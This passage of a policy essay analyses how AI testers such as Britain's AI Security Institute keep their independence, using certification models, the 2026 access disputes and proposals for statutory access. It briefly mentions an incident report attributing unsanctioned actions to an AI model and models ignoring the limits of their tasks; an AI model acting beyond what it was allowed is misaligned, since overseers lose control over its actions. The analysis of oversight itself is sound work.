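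Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, add a choice about how much detail a certificate gives. In an example based on their formulas, a good product is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, and a producer can give its product a chance e of being good by spending e²/2. If certificates reveal quality exactly, the owner of a bad product would pay almost 1 for a false certificate. Honest work earns the certifier 0.25 a period, so it will refuse that bribe only if it values the next period at least 80% as much as this one.

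Now suppose only two-thirds of good products get the top grade, and the rest share a lower grade with all the bad ones. The certifier still earns 0.25 a period. But the lower grade is now worth something, and a certifier that sells a false top grade gives up the ordinary fee. Its net gain from cheating falls to 0.75, and it stays honest if it values the next period at least 75% as much as this one.

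A developer will press less hard to avoid a bad result if it leaves the developer not much worse off than a good one would. AISI's anonymous reports may therefore have made it easier for the institute to be frank. But a third of good products in the example get no recognition, and neither does the AI developer whose safeguards lasted seven hours.

Both models also assume that buyers always recognise a false top certificate once they have used the product. If buyers recognised only half of these false certificates, the threshold for exact certificates would rise from 80% to 89%. If they recognised one in ten, it would rise to 98%. Serious faults in AI systems can be rare and hard to trace, so reputation is likely to be a weaker safeguard for AI testing than in either model.

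*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines the credit rating agencies' claim that they would never risk their reputation by inflating ratings. It finds that reputation disciplines an agency only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When those ratings become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates them once its reputation is good enough. The example of the AI tester that the public was 99% sure of suggests one possible reason, which is that a very good reputation can survive an inflated rating.

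A tester with plenty of other work would also depend less on any one developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want AISI to rely less on early access, though they are concerned more with its future relevance than with its honesty. They point to Inspect, its open-source testing software, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. They also suggest that AISI do more research on verifying AI systems and help private testing firms become trusted providers. Such work would give AISI something to fall back on if a developer stopped giving it access, provided that it did not overload the technical staff.

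### A shared gain and a private loss

When a tester publishes a failure, it becomes more credible, which benefits every developer with a clean result but hurts the developer that failed. Suppose five developers use the same tester and it publishes one developer's failure. If the other four developers' clean results each become worth 3 units more and the failed developer loses 8, the five together gain 4 units.

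Before the tests, each developer thinks it has one chance in five of being the one that fails. It can expect to gain

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.8

so all five would agree to a tester that publishes failures. After the tests, one of them has lost 8 and wishes that it had not agreed.

The failed developer cannot undo its loss by leaving, because the result is already public. In this example, a developer gains from another round only if its chance of failing is below 27%. If the failed developer still puts that chance at 20%, it does better to complain and stay. But it may have learned from the failure that its models are worse than it thought. The developers most likely to fail therefore have the most reason to leave, and theirs are the models the public most needs tested.

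Before the tester publishes, a developer could threaten to withdraw access, and this could serve it better than withdrawing access afterwards. The tester may take the first threat for a bluff. But a developer that expects to deal with the tester for years might carry out the threat once, even if doing so harmed it, so that the tester would believe the next one. A developer that dealt with the tester only once would have no reason to do this.

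Developers that never submit a model also get some of the shared gain. If credible testing makes voters less keen on strict laws, a firm that stays away benefits from this as much as one that takes part. It misses out only on the value of its own clean results, so that is the part of the gain that can motivate a developer to cooperate. The nine vaccine makers avoided a similar problem by making their promise together. AI developers could jointly promise to keep submitting models after a bad result, though each would still be tempted to break the promise when the bad result was its own.

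### The access disputes of 2024 and 2026

In 2024 critics complained that developers were not giving the British institute, AISI, access to models before release. By the end of that year AISI was testing both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, so that complaint is now mostly out of date. In the autumn of 2026 the dispute was about AISI losing access it had come to expect.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and the company did not say why.

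On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the firms were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

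The block lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

AISI's August incident report attributed most of the unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and within weeks Anthropic withheld the next model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. The timing might suggest retaliation, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic withheld the model from every foreign organisation. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it.

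American controls on Anthropic's models also began before the August report. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, according to a University of Surrey press release. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the controls were lifted on 1 July. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that month, in which he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on releases.

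A company in that position would have good reason to follow Washington's wishes whatever AISI had published. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, reports that some British officials suspected the United States had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but nobody had confirmed it. The later request came from the White House and also covered OpenAI.

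Anthropic gave no reason, so resentment of AISI's criticism remains possible. But these events would have been about as likely if AISI had published nothing critical, so they are little evidence of retaliation.

OpenAI's behaviour is more informative. AISI criticised its models in July and August, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI published an embarrassing result about that model in September, and it still tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. Anthropic also kept cooperating after Mythos 5.1, since AISI's researchers later studied Claude Opus 5.5 with a depth of access that normally requires a developer's help.

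These cases show that developers can keep cooperating with a tester after it criticises them publicly, at least for a few months, but not that the tester's credibility was the reason.

The autumn dispute also changes how to calculate the risk of publishing. In the inequality, p should include only the extra chance of losing access that the report creates. Suppose there is already a 30% chance that a foreign government will end access, whatever the tester publishes. In the first example, the access protected by silence is then worth only 70 on average, and the expected loss from publishing falls from 20 to 14, so the tester has less reason to hold back criticism.

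### Other reasons to let the tester in

Developers may cooperate for reasons that have little to do with persuading the public. The table compares four of them.

| What the developer gains | Does it need a publicly credible tester? | Would it lose this by leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results that persuade customers | Yes | Yes |
| Expert help in finding faults | No | Yes, unless another tester offers the same |
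| Government goodwill | Not much | Probably |
| Less pressure for new laws | Probably | Not if the other developers stay |

Developers clearly value the expert help. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) deep access for this work, including tools and details of their safeguards that are not public. A company that only wanted a government's name in its system card could have offered much less. But a developer can also get this help from a tester that never publishes anything.

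AISI's free expert advice may still support its independence indirectly, because a developer that withdrew access would lose that advice. Suppose that in an average year bad publicity from testing does a developer 5 units of harm, while its own clean results are worth 3 and the advice is worth 4. The developer stays, because the benefits total 7. If a private firm offered equally good advice for a fee of 1, the developer would leave, because it would give up only the clean results and the fee, a total of 4. A government tester can therefore publish more criticism without losing access if its advice is hard to replace, as it might be if it draws on classified information about weapons or hostile hackers.

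A government's goodwill matters most to a company when that government can do it serious harm or good. After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick's letter allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of trusted American organisations. The British government has less to offer or withhold, because no major developer is based in Britain. A developer can also earn goodwill by giving a tester access, whether or not the tester reports what it finds. Ministers who want a company's investment may prefer a tester that does not criticise the company publicly.

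A developer that hopes to avoid legislation has more reason to want a credible tester, because legislators are unlikely to accept testing in place of a law if they think the testing is a formality. This motive is strongest while a law is possible but not certain. It is also the motive most open to free-riding, since a law, or its absence, affects every developer alike, whether or not it gave the tester access.

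### Terms agreed before the test

A developer is most willing to accept publication before it knows the result, so a tester should settle the terms then. The agreement could give the tester the right to publish its main findings on every model it examines, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The developer could correct factual errors but not veto the report.

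Such an agreement prevents the developer from blocking a report on the model already under test, but not from withholding its next model. It would protect the tester better if it covered every major model for, say, two years, so that a single bad result could not end access. If both sides also published the terms, people would know when a report was due and notice if none appeared.

The weak point of these agreements is enforcement, because governments and companies often use memoranda of understanding to state intentions without expecting a court to enforce them. A developer that broke a public promise would still look worse than one that had never made it, which might deter a firm that sells to cautious customers. But the White House isn't bound by any agreement between AISI and a developer.

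Publication would harm a developer less if it had time to repair the fault first. The tester would report the fault privately, allow a fixed time to fix it, and then publish what it had found and whether the repair had worked. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way. It leaves attackers less to exploit, and the public still learns about faults that would stay hidden if they were reported and repaired only in private.

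Suppose, in the five-developer example, that a quick repair halves the failed developer's loss, from 8 to 4. A developer would then gain from another round if its chance of failing were below 43%, up from 27%, so more developers with weaker models would have a reason to stay. Pollrich and Wagner's model also supports this, because a developer has less reason to press for silence when the gap between a good result and a bad one is smaller.

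The delay before publication has to end on a fixed date, whether or not the developer agrees that the repair is finished. Otherwise, the developer could keep a finding unpublished by repairing the fault slowly. The delay also has to be short. If AISI had waited 90 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra to publish its report, OpenAI would already have released GPT-6.2 Astra. Some faults can't be repaired quickly. A filter can block a particular kind of request within days, but correcting a model's tendency to ignore the limits of its task may require more training. If the fault remains when the report is due, the tester should say so in the report.

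Neither arrangement helps if a developer refuses to sign, and the developers with the worst prospects have most reason to refuse.

### Whether the law should compel access

The Ada Lovelace Institute called for statutory powers in 2024 and made a more detailed proposal in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it wants a dedicated British regulator that can compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms appear. It praised AISI's technical skill but complained that AISI depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action.

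Two parliamentary committees have since made similar arguments. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights objected, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block those they consider too dangerous. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

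The second committee proposes separating testing from enforcement. According to a summary of its report by SCL, a technology-law society, a new regulator could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and forbid a release, while AISI would supply technical evidence. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. Developers had told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee heard that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

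This separation could preserve the working relationship through which AISI and developers fix faults. Some tension would remain, because developers will be more guarded with AISI if its findings can lead a regulator to stop a launch. If a government created a power to stop releases without a power to obtain models, developers might therefore share less. The committee avoids this mistake by asking for both powers.

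Supporters of voluntary access can point out that a law may give a tester access to a model without getting it much help from the developer. AISI's best work has relied on tools, safeguard details and explanations that developers chose to provide. A company compelled to give access could hand over what the law specified and make its engineers hard to reach. A statute could require "meaningful access", but it would be harder for a court to decide whether a company had given it.

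Britain also has limited power over firms based in America. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most large developers would probably accept that rather than give up the market. But such a law would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone outside the United States. It might have helped later in September, because the White House had only made a request, which a developer can more easily decline if it can point to a legal duty. An export order from Washington would have forced the developer to break one country's law or stay out of the other's market.

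This is why the University of Surrey's press release recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. In July, researchers had warned MPs that Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A treaty would address the cause of the September interruption more directly than a British statute, though a later American government could still withdraw from the treaty. An American law such as Gottheimer's bill would compel the developers themselves, but it would give an American agency access to their models, not AISI.

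The British government has so far relied on persuasion. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks companies to be transparent and to work with AISI on new standards, and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He announces no power to demand a model. The government can fairly claim that persuasion worked in October, when access returned within weeks without a law. But even Narayan cautioned that a country which relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

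The case for compulsion is strongest when a developer refuses testing or leaves after a bad result, because persuasion has already failed. When a developer still cooperates, agreeing in advance how results will be published and problems repaired would probably protect the tester's independence more than compulsion would, and AISI could seek such terms without waiting for Parliament.

A law would also have to protect publication. If it compelled developers to hand over models but let ministers decide which findings to release, AISI would no longer need to fear losing access. However, ministers would have their own reasons to withhold a result. They may want a developer to build a data centre in Britain, or to avoid a quarrel with the US government.
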